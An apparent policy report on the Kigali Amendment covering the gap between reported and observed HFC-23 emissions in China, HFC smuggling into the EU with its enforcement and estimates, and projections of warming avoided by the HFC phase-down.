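A country must destroy HFC-23 only "to the extent practicable", and the treaty gives no percentage. In the projects it pays for, the Multilateral Fund expects plants to keep HFC-23 emissions to 0.1% of HCFC-22 production. If Chinese plants have the world's average by-product rate, they made about 930,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 in 2023. On that assumption, China's performance depends entirely on which emissions figure one uses:

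| Emissions in 2023 | Tonnes of HFC-23 | Share of estimated HCFC-22 output |
|---|---|---|
| Reported for all of China | 902 | 0.1% |
| Observed in eastern China alone | 5,600 | 0.6% |

China would meet the fund's standard on its own figures and miss it by a wide margin on the observed ones. But that standard applies to projects the fund supports and does not define "practicable" for every party.

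The observed figure also includes all sources of HFC-23 in the region, while the duty covers only by-product gas from factories that make HCFCs or HFCs. A government could therefore argue that the rest came from other sources. TEAP's estimates would make this a weak argument for thousands of tonnes, but disproving it would require evidence from individual plants.

No one in the treaty system can collect that evidence without a government's consent. The Implementation Committee can gather information inside a country only when invited. SAP can estimate a region's emissions but not explain them, and TEAP's terms of reference prevent it from judging whether national policies have succeeded. TEAP says that only inspections of individual facilities, by operators or national authorities, can settle whether the facilities' reports cover every release.

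Outsiders have more influence when they control money or market access. The Multilateral Fund requires independent verification before it releases further payments for HFC-23 projects. Mexico's plant has such a project, and its reported emissions fell from 129 tonnes in 2021 to less than 0.01 tonnes in 2023, but there are no recent air measurements to check this.

The EU bans the sale of fluorinated gases unless the producer or importer can show that any HFC-23 produced in making them was destroyed or recovered. The evidence must identify the factory, including any plant that made HCFC-22 as an ingredient. A Chinese exporter therefore has a commercial reason to document HFC-23 destruction, but only for gas it wants to sell in the EU.

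### Five years of decisions

The parties have gradually asked for more detail, as their decisions since 2022 show:

| Year | Decision | Main requests |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | XXXIV/7 | A TEAP report on which chemical processes create HFC-23 and how plants can control it |
| 2023 | XXXV/7 | Reports on HFC-23 emissions from TEAP and SAP |
| 2024 | XXXVI/3 | Updated reports, governments' methods for estimating emissions, and more air monitoring and research |
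| 2025 | XXXVII/2 | Further analysis of the gap, and voluntary data on HFC-23 that plants generated, captured, destroyed and stored |
| 2026 | MOP 38 decision | Voluntary sharing of emissions estimates based on air measurements, and more analysis by SAP |

HFC-23 took up more time in negotiating groups at the 2025 talks than any other subject, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency. Canada, the EU, Norway and Switzerland, which sponsored the proposal, wanted updated reports, a better understanding of how governments calculate their emissions, and information from countries that had not yet supplied it. Norway and the EU said that the parties were still far from understanding the discrepancy.

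Some delegates saw little point in asking for the same reports again. One said that any new findings could go into the four-yearly scientific assessment due in 2026, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025). The sceptics were right that repeated reports had changed little, since the panels reached the same main conclusions in 2025 as in 2024. But waiting for the assessment would not have produced the missing plant data either. The two panels said they needed more information about possible emissions from plants and processes.

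The sharpest dispute began when one delegation proposed asking the panels for more detail on the discrepancy "in Eastern China that began around 2015". Others objected to naming a region, and negotiators removed the phrase. They also dropped a request for adequate funding to help developing countries cut HFC-23 emissions. The Bulletin does not identify the delegations on either side of the argument over naming the region, so it does not show what position China took.

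The final text, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVII/2*, expresses appreciation for the parties' "concerted efforts" since the Amendment took effect. It invites governments to examine their own HFC-23 emissions and to encourage research on the sources. China, the EU, Peru and Russia sent more information, but TEAP still could not explain the gap.

At MOP 38 in November 2026, the parties encouraged governments to share estimates based on air measurements, along with any related analysis. This could help where a country has not published results from its stations. But sharing is voluntary, and governments have the least reason to share measurements that contradict their reports.

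### The faster response to CFC-11

The parties had faced a similar problem with CFC-11, which was once common in insulating foam. In 2018 scientists reported that its emissions had risen unexpectedly, although production for such uses should have ended worldwide by 2010. A year later, researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell sharply. At the parties' request, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) investigated possible sources and published its findings in the *Decision XXX/3 TEAP Task Force Report on Unexpected Emissions of Trichlorofluoromethane (CFC-11)* (2019).

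HFC-23 emissions have fallen much less since Stanley and colleagues drew attention to them in 2020 than CFC-11 emissions did, probably in part because the two gases have different legal status. New CFC-11 for foam was illegal, so finding it was enough to show wrongdoing. But a factory that makes HCFC-22 for feedstock creates HFC-23 legally, so an inspector has to establish how much escaped and whether the operator could have prevented it.

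Investigators could also trace CFC-11 through the companies that made, sold and used it, and field investigations by campaigners pointed to Chinese foam manufacturers. HFC-23 that escapes from a vent has no sales to trace, so finding it requires access to the plant or measurements close by.

Chinese enforcement was probably the main reason CFC-11 emissions fell. The authorities inspected foam makers and acted against illegal CFC-11 producers, and the decline began soon afterwards. HFC-23 should in some ways be easier to police, because China reported emissions from only 23 facilities in 2024. But the CFC-11 came from illegal businesses outside the official figures, whereas if licensed plants are releasing HFC-23, the ministry would have to admit that its own checks had missed most of the emissions.

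## Smuggling of HFCs into the European Union

Smugglers can profit from ordinary refrigerants wherever quotas have pushed up the price, whereas waste HFC-23 is worth little to them. Quotas raised prices in the European Union, which cut its HFC supply earlier and faster than the Kigali Amendment required. Campaigners and chemical producers have estimated the illegal trade at anywhere from about 16% of the EU's legal limit to a third of the legal market, but trade records only partly support these estimates.

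### Why smuggling pays

Under the EU's 2014 regulation, firms have needed a quota since 2015 to place HFCs on the EU market, which means supplying or using them there for the first time. The total quota, measured in CO2e, falls in steps:

| From | EU cut from its baseline | Kigali cut for most developed countries |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 37% | None |
| 2021 | 55% | 10% |
| 2024 | 69% | 40% |
| 2030 | About 95% | 70% |

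The baselines differ, so the percentages are only roughly comparable. The 2030 figure comes from an EU regulation that replaced the original schedule in 2024.

Firms stocked up before the 2018 cut. Bulk imports were 21% higher in 2017 than in 2016, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *Doors Wide Open* (2019). Prices still rose, peaking in 2018 at 6 to 13 times their 2015 level, according to the same group's *Europe's Most Chilling Crime* (2021). The same gases stayed cheap outside the EU, where most countries had no HFC limits yet.

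In 2020 a Turkish supplier told the group's undercover investigators that a French customer paid €150–160 for a cylinder of refrigerant and resold it for €300–400. Taking the middle of each range:

- Purchase price: €155
- Resale price: €350
- Gross profit: €195, or 126% of the purchase price

Transport costs and bribes would reduce the profit. Traders in Romania put the bribes at €20–30 per cylinder. The French firm denied trading in HFCs.

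A smuggler's main saving is the cost of the quota. Firms can buy quota from one another, and in mid-2025 it cost an average of €16 per tonne of CO2e, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *Fakes, Fraud and F-Gases* (2026). At that price, the quota for a 12 kg cylinder would cost:

- HFC-134a: 12 kg × 1,430 = 17.2 tonnes CO2e, or about €275
- R-404A: 12 kg × 3,922 = 47.1 tonnes CO2e, or about €753

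R-404A, a blend common in supermarket refrigeration, therefore offers smugglers a larger saving. Its share of the gas that European authorities seized doubled from 18% in 2019 to 36% in 2020. A ban on refilling large refrigeration systems with newly made R-404A, which began in 2020, may also have led some buyers to the black market.

National taxes can widen the price gap. Spain taxes HFCs according to their GWP. Legal HFC-134a cost about €40 per kilogram there when investigators found 18 online sellers asking less than €20.

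### How smugglers avoid the quota

In the early years, many importers brought in more gas than their quota allowed and declared it at customs. Officers could look up a firm's annual quota but not how much of it the firm had already used. An importer could also claim that part of a shipment was for re-export.

The way the EU allocated quotas made these checks harder. Established firms received 89% of the total, and newcomers shared the rest equally, which attracted many small companies. The number of bulk importers rose from 282 in 2015 to 1,675 in 2019. A newcomer in 2019 could expect a quota of about 5,000 tonnes CO2e, enough for 3.5 tonnes of HFC-134a. A firm with a small but genuine quota could import far more than it was allowed, then close before anyone penalised it.

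Other smugglers abuse the transit rules, under which importers pay no duty and use no quota while their goods cross the EU to a declared destination. In July 2020 Dutch officials seized 14 tonnes of HFCs in Rotterdam that had come from China through Hamburg. The papers gave Lithuania as the destination, but investigators found that the gas was going to Poland.

Some traders mislabel HFCs. They may describe them as HFO-1234yf, a newer car refrigerant that needs no HFC quota, or label new gas as reclaimed (used gas cleaned for resale). Others hide cylinders in vans, lorries and passenger coaches, often in small loads.

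### Changing routes

Most of the gas comes from China, but the routes into the EU have changed. The table is based on reports by the Environmental Investigation Agency, including *More Chilling Than Ever* (2024).

| Period | Main routes |
|---|---|
| 2018–2019 | Through Russia and Ukraine to Poland, and through Türkiye and Albania to south-eastern Europe |
| 2020–2021 | Into Romania from Ukraine, or from Türkiye through Bulgaria |
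| 2022–2023 | From Türkiye through Bulgaria by road, or by sea to Spain |
| 2025–2026 | To Italy from Albania, or from Türkiye through Bulgaria and Romania |

The list partly reflects where investigators chose to look, but some of the changes have plausible explanations. Poland and Bulgaria increased enforcement before Romania became prominent, and traders said the war in Ukraine had disrupted supplies from there.

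The Balkan routes were still active in 2026. In July, Greek police arrested a member of a ring that brought refrigerant from Albania, Focus FM reported. In August, HuffPost Greece reported that customs officers had seized 1,296 cylinders at the borders with Türkiye and North Macedonia. Journalismfund Europe's *The Online Market for Super-Pollutant Gases*, a cross-border investigation from November, found sellers on Alibaba, Facebook Marketplace and Made-in-China willing to ship HFCs to Europe without asking for the necessary documents.

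### How large is the illegal trade?

The Environmental Investigation Agency made its first estimate for 2018. Using customs records of imports and exports, it calculated that firms had placed up to 117.5 million tonnes CO2e on the market, 16.3 million tonnes (16%) above the quota of 101.2 million.

This method misses gas that never went through customs. It may also count some legal gas as illegal, because a few uses, such as medical inhalers and semiconductor manufacturing, did not need quota. Some customs codes cover several gases, so analysts have to estimate the mixture before they can convert tonnes to CO2e.

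In 2021 the group also compared customs records with the EU's HFC register, where firms declare their own trade. Customs had recorded 9.1 million tonnes CO2e more imports in 2019 than the register, which the group treated as evidence of illegal trade. But its data show that customs had recorded more exports in CO2e too:

| Customs figure minus register figure, 2019 | Tonnes of gas | Million tonnes CO2e |
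|---|---|---|
| Imports | +4,207 | +9.1 |
| Exports | −417 | +6.3 |
| Imports minus exports | +4,624 | +2.8 |

With exports subtracted, the unexplained supply was 2.8 million tonnes CO2e, less than 3% of the quota. By weight it was 4,624 tonnes, which would be nearly 8 million tonnes CO2e at the average GWP of that year's imports. The result therefore depends heavily on which gases the analyst assumes were in the shipments.

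The group's best-known estimate, also from 2021, is that illegal trade was probably 20–30% of legal trade, or up to about 30 million tonnes CO2e a year. The group made this judgement from gaps in trade records, seizures, offers to its investigators and other estimates, and said that no one could measure the trade accurately. One of those other estimates came from the regional government of Hesse in Germany, which surveyed car repair shops and found that about 25% of the HFC-134a they used appeared to be illegal. The survey is more independent than most of the evidence, but it covered only one gas in one region.

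Chemical producers arrived at a higher figure. EFCTC's *The Biggest Black Market You've Never Heard Of*, by the European Fluorocarbons Technical Committee, their trade body, used an analysis by the consultancy Oxera. It added together two amounts for 2018:

- 19 million tonnes CO2e, the difference between China's recorded exports to the EU and the EU's recorded imports from China
- 15 million tonnes, from growth in Chinese exports to the EU's neighbours that the trade body considered too fast to be normal

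The total of 34 million tonnes is about a third of the legal market. The second part of the estimate is weaker because it assumes that smugglers took the excess into the EU. Some of it could have met growing demand in the neighbouring countries or been stockpiled there.

Campaigners and producers both have an interest in a high estimate of smuggling. The Environmental Investigation Agency wants governments to phase out HFCs faster, and producers lose sales to cheap illegal gas. In 2022 the industry put its lost profits at up to €640 million a year. The two groups' estimates are also not fully independent, because the campaigners cited an industry estimate of up to 30% to support their own range.

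The European Environment Agency, which publishes the EU's official supply figures, has been more cautious. Its figures leave out illegal imports, which it has called "alleged", according to NewPages' *European F gas phase down remains on track*. Everitt's *European HFC phase-out remains on track* (2026) reports that, on these figures, legal supply in 2025 was 2% below the maximum. This suggests that registered firms as a group kept within the limit, but the figures do not cover any gas those firms did not declare.

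### Comparing exporters' and importers' records

Suppose China records 1,000 tonnes of HFC exports to the EU in a year, but EU countries record only 800 tonnes of imports from China. The missing 200 tonnes could consist of:

- 70 tonnes that left China in December and arrived in January
- 60 tonnes that passed through an EU port on the way to another country
- 30 tonnes that the two customs services classified under different codes
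- 40 tonnes that importers hid or misdeclared

Only the last 40 tonnes are smuggled, but an analyst with only the two totals sees a gap of 200 tonnes. Smuggling also leaves no gap when an importer without quota declares a shipment correctly, because both countries then record the same amount.

The size of the gap between Chinese export records and EU import records for 2018 depends heavily on the data used. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, found that China recorded 120,751 tonnes of exports to the EU, more than twice the 54,955 tonnes of imports the EU recorded. Oxera found a difference of only 27%. The campaign group used broad international codes that also cover some other chemicals, which may explain part of the disagreement. By 2019, the gap in the group's figures had shrunk to about 7%.

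Trade through third countries is even harder to interpret. In 2020 Türkiye recorded 706 tonnes of HFC exports to the EU, while the EU recorded 160 tonnes of imports from Türkiye. The group saw the gap as a sign of undeclared gas. But customs services generally record imports by country of origin and exports by destination, so Chinese gas sold through Türkiye could legally appear in Turkish records as an export to the EU and in EU records as an import from China.

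### Does smuggling put the EU in breach of Kigali?

Smuggling at the estimated scale would undermine the EU's own regulation, but it would not put the EU over its Kigali limit. The EU's reported consumption in 2024 was 28% of its baseline, and the limit was 60%. Adding illegal gas equal to 30% of legal supply would raise consumption to about 36% of the baseline.

An even higher estimate would not change this. *Illegaler Handel* (Stuttgarter Nachrichten, 2026) put the black market at more than 40% of the fluorinated gases traded in the EU. At 40%, illegal gas would equal two-thirds of legal supply, and consumption would be about 47% of the baseline.

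Air measurements offer a partial check on smuggling, since smuggled refrigerant also leaks. De Longueville and colleagues found that observed HFC emissions in north-western Europe generally matched governments' inventories. But inventories may include some smuggled gas if they estimate leaks from the amount of equipment in use. The study also did not cover Italy, Spain, Poland and Romania, where investigators and customs officers have found much of the illegal trade.

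### Seizures and penalties

The European Anti-Fraud Office (OLAF) supplies intelligence and coordinates operations between countries, but national authorities seize the gas and prosecute smugglers. OLAF made HFC smuggling an operational priority in early 2020, when Italian customs seized 12.5 tonnes in Lombardy (OLAF, 2020). That summer it helped Romania stop a much larger shipment, described in OLAF's *76 tonnes of illicit refrigerant gases detained in Romania* (2020). The gas had travelled from China to Türkiye and then by lorry to Romania, for five buyers. Four were not registered to import HFCs, and the fifth did not have enough quota. Romania sent the gas back to Türkiye.

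Spain has brought some of the largest criminal cases. In 2021 the authorities arrested five people, seized 27 tonnes of HFCs and found evidence that the group had already smuggled another 180 tonnes, according to EU Reporter's *Fraud against the environment* (2021). A year later they broke up a network that had kept gas in Spain after declaring that it was in transit to destinations outside the EU. They arrested 27 people and seized 110 tonnes. The network had laundered its profits through a fake travel agency, where customers disguised their payments for HFCs as holiday purchases.

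In a large joint operation in October 2021, one week of inspections found at least 2,100 cylinders worth over €10 million, according to OLAF's *€10 million worth of illicit refrigerant gases seized* (2021). That is nearly €4,800 per cylinder, so either many of them were much larger than usual or the valuation was too high. A six-month joint operation in 2024, involving 16 EU countries, Türkiye and Ukraine, intercepted gas equivalent to more than 400,000 tonnes of CO2, according to OLAF's *JCO KHIONE* (2024). In October 2025 Spain stopped a lorry carrying 12 tonnes of gas worth about €413,000, according to OLAF (2025).

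The Environmental Investigation Agency counted 545 tonnes of HFCs seized in Europe in 2020, about 250 tonnes in 2023 and about 670 tonnes in 2024. More seizures can mean more smuggling, more enforcement or better reporting. The agency's first count for 2020, for example, was only 281 tonnes, although its later figure also covered Britain and Norway.

Seizures are small compared with estimates of the illegal trade. In 2020, authorities seized HFCs equivalent to about 1.7 million tonnes of CO2. If smugglers brought in the equivalent of 20–30 million tonnes that year, authorities seized 6–9% of the total.

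Penalties were often light. When the group surveyed EU governments and the UK in 2021, eight of the 19 that replied had started proceedings in the previous two years, but only four reported penalties. The highest was about €133,000, for a Hungarian company that had tried to sell 423 banned disposable cylinders. That is €314 per cylinder, roughly what one might have sold for. Malta could not prosecute over shipments stopped at the border because the gas had not yet reached the market. As in the early American cases, a smuggler could treat such risks as a business expense.

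Authorities can also pursue smugglers through tax investigations, because smugglers often evade VAT as well as quotas. In March 2025 Romania prosecuted two companies over about €2 million in losses from untaxed refrigerant sales. In October a Spanish tax investigation led to the seizure of 53 tonnes of gas and nearly €1 million in cash.

### What the 2024 regulation changed

In February 2024 the EU adopted a new regulation that phases out HFCs completely by 2050. It also dealt with several of the weaknesses that smugglers had used:

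| Earlier weakness | Change | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Customs could not see how much quota a firm had used | National customs systems must connect to the quota system from March 2025 | By February 2026, Belgium may have been the only country connected |
| Sellers used refillable cylinders once and threw them away | Importers must prove that a return scheme exists, or lose the cylinders | Many sellers still do not offer returns |
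| Fines could be lower than the value of the gas | Maximum fines must be at least five times that value, or eight times for repeat offences | Countries still choose the fines they impose |
| Sellers did not have to prove that their gas came under a quota | The European Commission may add a tracing system | It had not done so by April 2026 |

New applicants for quota now need three years' experience in the business, and only one company can register at each address. Firms that use the transit procedure must register, and gas can enter or leave transit only at designated customs offices. Countries can no longer send illegal shipments back, as Romania did in 2020.

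The higher fines could matter if courts use them. For the €350 cylinder described earlier, the maximum fine must be at least €1,750. A smuggler who loses the cylinder also loses the €155 paid for it. If every seizure led to a €1,750 fine, smuggling would stop being profitable once the authorities caught about 9% of cylinders:

195 ÷ (195 + 1,750 + 155) ≈ 9%

That is at the top of the 6–9% range for 2020. But the regulation sets no minimum fine, and a much smaller fine would leave smuggling profitable at that rate of detection.

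The lack of a tracing system may be the more serious gap. A firm has to show quota only when HFCs first enter the EU market. After that, the gas can move freely between 27 countries, and an inspector who finds a suspicious cylinder in a warehouse may be unable to prove it is illegal. Since 2021, Germany has required sellers to document the quota behind their gas, but the EU as a whole has no such requirement.

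### What investigators found in Italy

In 2025, after the new rules took effect, the Environmental Investigation Agency sent undercover investigators to Italian refrigerant sellers. A representative of one importer said that it sold 6,000–7,000 cylinders a year, while its parent company had enough quota for about 3,200. He also said that the importer sold newly made R-404A but invoiced it as another refrigerant. A junior employee at a second company offered to do the same, but a senior colleague later withdrew the offer. A representative of an Albanian supplier claimed that the supplier had half the market in southern Italy.

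Sellers may exaggerate to impress a buyer, so these statements do not prove the amounts involved. The first company and its parent rejected the findings. An Italian distributor that the group linked to the Albanian supplier denied knowingly selling new gas as reclaimed.

The prices are firmer evidence. The table compares what service companies usually pay with what the sellers asked, and adds the cost of quota at €16 per tonne CO2e.

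| Euros per kilogram | Usual price | Average offer | Cost of quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| HFC-134a | 35 | 28 | 23 |
| R-404A, newly made | 80 | 38 | 63 |
| R-449A | 55 | 52 | 22 |
| R-452A | 80 | 47 | 34 |

Quota for the R-404A would have cost more than the sellers were asking for the gas. Even a firm that had received its quota cheaply from the EU would have earned more by selling the quota than the gas. The R-449A offer was close to the usual price, so its price alone does not make it suspicious.

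A low price can also mean the gas is counterfeit. Since January 2025, the EU has banned refilling any refrigeration equipment with newly made gases that have a GWP of 2,500 or more, such as R-404A, but reclaimed gas is allowed until 2030. The Environmental Investigation Agency found that many shops had stopped selling R-404A openly, which suggests the ban had some effect. Some sellers now disguise it as reclaimed gas or as a blend with a lower GWP. The Polish organisation Prozon tested refrigerant from a supplier offering a tonne of cheap R-449A and found that it was R-404A.

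Smuggling could soon become more profitable. The EU's annual quota falls from about 43 million tonnes CO2e to 22 million in 2027, and many supermarkets still depend on HFCs. HFC prices will probably rise unless these supermarkets switch to other refrigerants or reuse more gas.

### No agreement at the treaty level

The Montreal Protocol leaves most enforcement against smuggling to national governments. It encourages but does not require them to report illegal trade, and the Secretariat has called the number of reported cases "quite low".

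Governments can also check with each other before a shipment leaves, through a voluntary system called informal prior informed consent. If a firm asks to export 20 tonnes of R-410A, for example, the exporting country's ozone office can ask the importing country's office whether the buyer has permission to import it. In 2023–2024 officials made 5,834 of these queries, covering about 250,000 tonnes of controlled substances. The system has stopped an estimated 7,000 tonnes of illegal trade over the past decade, but most international trade in these substances takes place outside it.

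At a workshop in late 2025, participants discussed digital licensing, better tracking of gas after import and a ban on disposable cylinders. Developing countries said they struggled to monitor HFC blends because many blends lack their own customs codes. Several participants praised the voluntary checks, but proposals to make the system more formal met strong resistance.

That disagreement may partly explain why MOP 38 ended without a decision on licensing and illegal trade. The Ozone Secretariat did not say which countries objected or why. Stricter rules would mean more work for small ozone offices, and compulsory checks could delay legal shipments from one country if another country's government replied slowly. The parties usually decide by consensus, so a few objections can block even a voluntary measure.

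## How much warming the phase-down avoids

If every country complies with the Kigali Amendment, HFCs will contribute about 0.04°C of warming in 2100. Without controls, they are projected to contribute roughly 0.3–0.5°C. The difference is the warming avoided, which can only be estimated because the future without controls won't happen. The newest ozone assessment estimates it at up to 0.4°C. But if countries would have used less HFC than projected even without the treaty, the Amendment's own contribution is closer to 0.1–0.3°C.

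### From demand to temperature

Velders, Daniel and colleagues (2022) set out the calculation step by step in *Projections of hydrofluorocarbon (HFC) emissions and the resulting global warming*. They modelled 10 HFCs, 12 uses and 11 regions, and repeated the same steps for each possible future.

| Step | Method | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Demand without the Amendment | Demand follows population in developed countries and GDP in developing ones | Use per person in developing countries levels off at the highest level in the developed world |
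| Demand under the Amendment | Reduce each region's consumption to its Kigali limit | Every country joins and complies, and the substitutes have a GWP of 10 or less |
| Leakage | Multiply the bank by a yearly leakage rate for each use | The rates, based on developed countries' reports, do not change |
| Concentration | Add each year's emissions to the air and subtract the gas that breaks down | Each gas keeps the same atmospheric lifetime |
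| Heating effect | Multiply the concentration by the heat that each unit of gas traps | That amount of heat stays the same |
| Temperature | Put the heating effect into a simple climate model | The simple model responds as larger ones do |

Scientists call the heating effect radiative forcing and measure it in watts per square metre of the Earth's surface (W/m²).

For the years up to 2019, Velders and colleagues adjusted the consumption data until the calculated emissions matched those derived from air measurements. After that, the results depend mostly on demand. They used one standard scenario with fast economic growth and one with slow growth, so they give a range for each result. The ranges do not include possible errors in leakage rates, lifetimes or the climate model, which they considered less important because they wanted to compare futures, not to predict an exact temperature.

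Estimates for 2100 are especially uncertain because many HFCs do not last long in the air. HFC-134a has a lifetime of 14 years, so the share of a tonne emitted in 2050 that is still there in 2100 is:

e^(−50/14) ≈ 3%

Warming in 2100 depends heavily on emissions in the last few decades of the century, although earlier emissions also contribute because some HFCs last longer and the oceans store some of the heat. Demand in those last decades is the hardest to predict, and Velders and colleagues simply extended their assumptions for 2020–2050 to the end of the century.

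### How the estimates have changed

The 0.5°C figure predates the Amendment. In 2013, Xu, Zaelke and colleagues calculated that replacing HFCs with low-GWP substitutes could avoid as much as 0.5°C of warming by the end of the century (quoted in IGSD's *Montreal Protocol Is Successfully Tackling Climate Threat After Saving Ozone Layer*, 2026). In 2009, Velders and colleagues projected rapid growth in HFC use, and they did so again in 2015 with newer data. Later estimates have mostly used the 2015 projection as their baseline for HFC use without controls.

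| Estimate | HFC emissions in 2050 without controls | HFC warming in 2100 without controls | HFC warming in 2100 under Kigali | Avoided by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, 2013 | Rapid growth | – | – | Up to 0.5°C |
| Velders and colleagues, 2015 | 4.0–5.3 billion tonnes CO2e | Up to 0.5°C | – | – |
| 2018 ozone assessment | As in 2015 | 0.3–0.5°C | Below 0.1°C | 0.2–0.4°C |
| Velders and colleagues, 2022 | As in 2015 | 0.28–0.44°C | 0.04°C | 0.24–0.40°C |
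| 2022 ozone assessment | As in 2015 | 0.3–0.5°C | 0.04°C | 0.3–0.5°C |
| 2026 ozone assessment | – | – | – | Up to 0.4°C |

Observed emissions in 2019 were about 0.8 billion tonnes, not counting HFC-23, so the 2015 projection implies five- to sevenfold growth in about 30 years.

The 2018 figures appear in IGSD's *Attachment 2018 Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2018). By 2022, scientists had lowered their estimate of the warming HFCs would cause under the Amendment from just under 0.1°C to 0.04°C. The industry page *Global and European HFC reported emissions* reports that the 2022 assessment's projection of total emissions in 2020–2050 was 14–18 billion tonnes CO2e lower than the 2018 assessment's.

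One reason was that observed emissions were already below the 2015 projection. The projection was about right for HFC-134a, but emissions of HFC-143a in 2017–2019 were 40% lower than projected. That gas is used mainly in R-404A, a supermarket refrigerant, and developing countries had bought much less of it than projected. The data for China were particularly poor. One study estimated that China consumed 6,400 tonnes of HFC-143a in 2013, but a later study that accounted for exports estimated 800 tonnes.

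The 2022 assessment, which NOAA published with other agencies, seems to show a larger benefit than the 2018 one, but most of the increase probably comes from rounding. Subtracting 0.04°C from the rounded range of 0.3–0.5°C gives 0.26–0.46°C, which rounds to 0.3–0.5°C. The same subtraction from the unrounded range in Velders and colleagues gives 0.24–0.40°C, which rounds to 0.2–0.4°C.

The 2022 estimate also leaves out HFC-23, which caused 15% of the heating from HFCs in 2020.

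The University of York's *10 Years of Kigali* (2026) gives the 2026 assessment's estimate of up to 0.4°C of avoided warming. Lucy Carpenter, a professor at the university, is one of the assessment's four co-chairs. The estimate is closer to the unrounded calculation than to the familiar 0.5°C, which the Ozone Secretariat still used in its October 2026 anniversary note.

### What would have happened anyway

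The 2026 assessment's baseline is a scenario in which nobody ever controls HFCs. The 0.4°C of avoided warming is therefore the effect of all HFC policy, including EU rules that are ten years older than the Amendment. Any estimate of what the Amendment adds has to assume what governments and companies would have done without it.

Velders and colleagues also modelled a middle scenario without the Amendment. It includes laws that the EU, the United States, Japan and several other countries had adopted by the end of 2020, and the lower use of some HFCs since 2015.

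| Scenario | Emissions in 2050 (billion tonnes CO2e) | Heating effect in 2050 (W/m²) | HFC warming in 2100 | Further warming that Kigali avoids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 4.0–5.3 | 0.22–0.25 | 0.28–0.44°C | 0.24–0.40°C |
| Existing laws and trends | 1.9–3.6 | 0.13–0.18 | 0.14–0.31°C | 0.10–0.27°C |
| Kigali Amendment | 0.9–1.0 | 0.09–0.10 | 0.04°C | – |

The last column comes from subtracting 0.04°C from each end of the range. Changing the comparison reduces the Amendment's calculated benefit by a third at the high end and more than half at the low end, although the Amendment and the emissions under it are the same.

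An industry page, *Contribution of short-lived climate pollutants to global warming*, gives similar figures from the 2021 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body. HFCs would add 0.1–0.3°C of warming between 2019 and 2100 with only the national rules that governments had decided on before Kigali, and less than 0.02°C with the Amendment as well.

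Velders and colleagues estimated that the rules in the EU, the United States and Japan reduce emissions in 2050 by 0.4–0.5 billion tonnes, about a quarter of the difference between the first two scenarios. Most of the rest comes from lower expected use of HFC-125 and HFC-143a in refrigeration. This is largely a correction to an old forecast, so it is not clearly an effect of the treaty or the laws. Some companies may have changed refrigerants early because they expected limits, but the emissions data cannot show their reasons.

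The middle scenario may also understate the Amendment's effect. It treats the AIM Act as independent of Kigali, although the American law closely follows the treaty. Without the Amendment, Congress might have passed a weaker law or none. But the scenario also assumes that no other government would have acted later in the century, which overstates the Amendment's effect. China, for example, might have restricted HFCs for its own reasons.

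Most of the emissions reductions the Amendment adds are in developing countries. At the high end of the middle scenario, China accounts for 34% of emissions in 2050 and India for 19%, while developed countries' emissions have been falling since about 2020. Two studies give similar projections for China's emissions in 2050 without new controls. A 2019 study by Li, Zhang and colleagues projected about 0.9 billion tonnes, and Velders and colleagues projected 0.9–1.3 billion. Their projections for China under the Amendment differ more, at 0.20 and 0.43 billion tonnes.

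Even with full compliance, the heating from HFCs should rise from 0.044 W/m² in 2020 to a peak of about 0.1 W/m² around mid-century, according to a chapter of the 2022 assessment published by NOAA (2022). The highest of the earlier projections without the Amendment had it above 0.4 W/m² in 2050 and still rising.

### The figures in speeches and briefings

Officials often quote three other figures: 80 billion tonnes, 0.1°C and 1°C.

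**More than 80 billion tonnes CO2e by 2050.** In its anniversary note, the Ozone Secretariat gives this as the total emissions that the Amendment will prevent. In the same note, emissions without the Amendment rise from 1.45 billion tonnes in 2020 to 4.26 billion in 2050. If they rose in a straight line, the total over those 30 years would be:

30 × (1.45 + 4.26) ÷ 2 ≈ 86 billion tonnes

To avoid 80 billion tonnes of that, the world would have to emit only about 6 billion tonnes of HFCs in 30 years. But Velders and colleagues expect emissions of 0.8–1.0 billion tonnes a year under the Amendment, or about 27 billion in total, which would leave about 59 billion tonnes avoided. The Secretariat's total of 80 billion would be possible if most of the growth in emissions without the Amendment came early, but those emissions would then have to average about 3.6 billion tonnes a year.

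The starting figure also looks too high. Observed emissions in 2019 were about 0.8 billion tonnes, or just over 1 billion with HFC-23. This may be because the Secretariat's figures cover more gases than the Amendment does. The Secretariat's 2050 figure is close to the 4.3 billion tonnes that Purohit and colleagues projected in 2020 for all fluorinated gases.

The scenarios from Velders and colleagues allow another rough estimate. Suppose that the yearly benefit grows in a straight line from zero in 2020 to its 2050 level:

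- Compared with no controls: 30 × (3.1 to 4.3) ÷ 2 ≈ 47–65 billion tonnes
- Compared with existing laws and trends: 30 × (1.0 to 2.6) ÷ 2 = 15–39 billion tonnes

Both amounts are large, but the second is less than half the official figure. A total in CO2e also depends on the GWPs used to calculate it. The IPCC's 2021 values are about 10% higher than the study's, so using them would raise the tonnes avoided by about a tenth without changing the temperature.

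IGSD also cites a total of 420 billion tonnes by 2100, from a question-and-answer document in the 2022 assessment. If 80 billion tonnes of that come before 2050, about four-fifths of the total comes later.

The figure of **0.1°C avoided by mid-century** is plausible only compared with a world with few or no HFC controls. The IPCC estimates that HFCs would add 0.04–0.08°C between 2019 and 2050 under national rules alone, and less than 0.02°C with the Amendment. On these figures, the Amendment would avoid roughly 0.02–0.06°C by 2050, or slightly more.

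At the parties' meeting in November 2026, Meg Seki, who heads the Ozone Secretariat, used a figure of **up to 1°C** of warming avoided by 2100, the Secretariat reported. The figure combines the Amendment with more efficient cooling. Liang and colleagues wrote in the 2022 assessment that better efficiency could cut greenhouse gas emissions by about as much as the Amendment, and doubling the 0.5°C estimate for the Amendment alone gives 1°C. Doubling the range from Velders and colleagues would give about 0.5–0.8°C.

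Making air conditioners more efficient reduces emissions from power stations rather than from refrigerants. A more efficient unit uses less electricity, so a coal-fired power station burns less coal to run it. The saving is small if the electricity comes from solar panels. The UN Environment Programme and the International Energy Agency estimated in 2020 that efficiency and new refrigerants together could avoid 210–460 billion tonnes of CO2e over four decades, depending on how fast electricity becomes cleaner.

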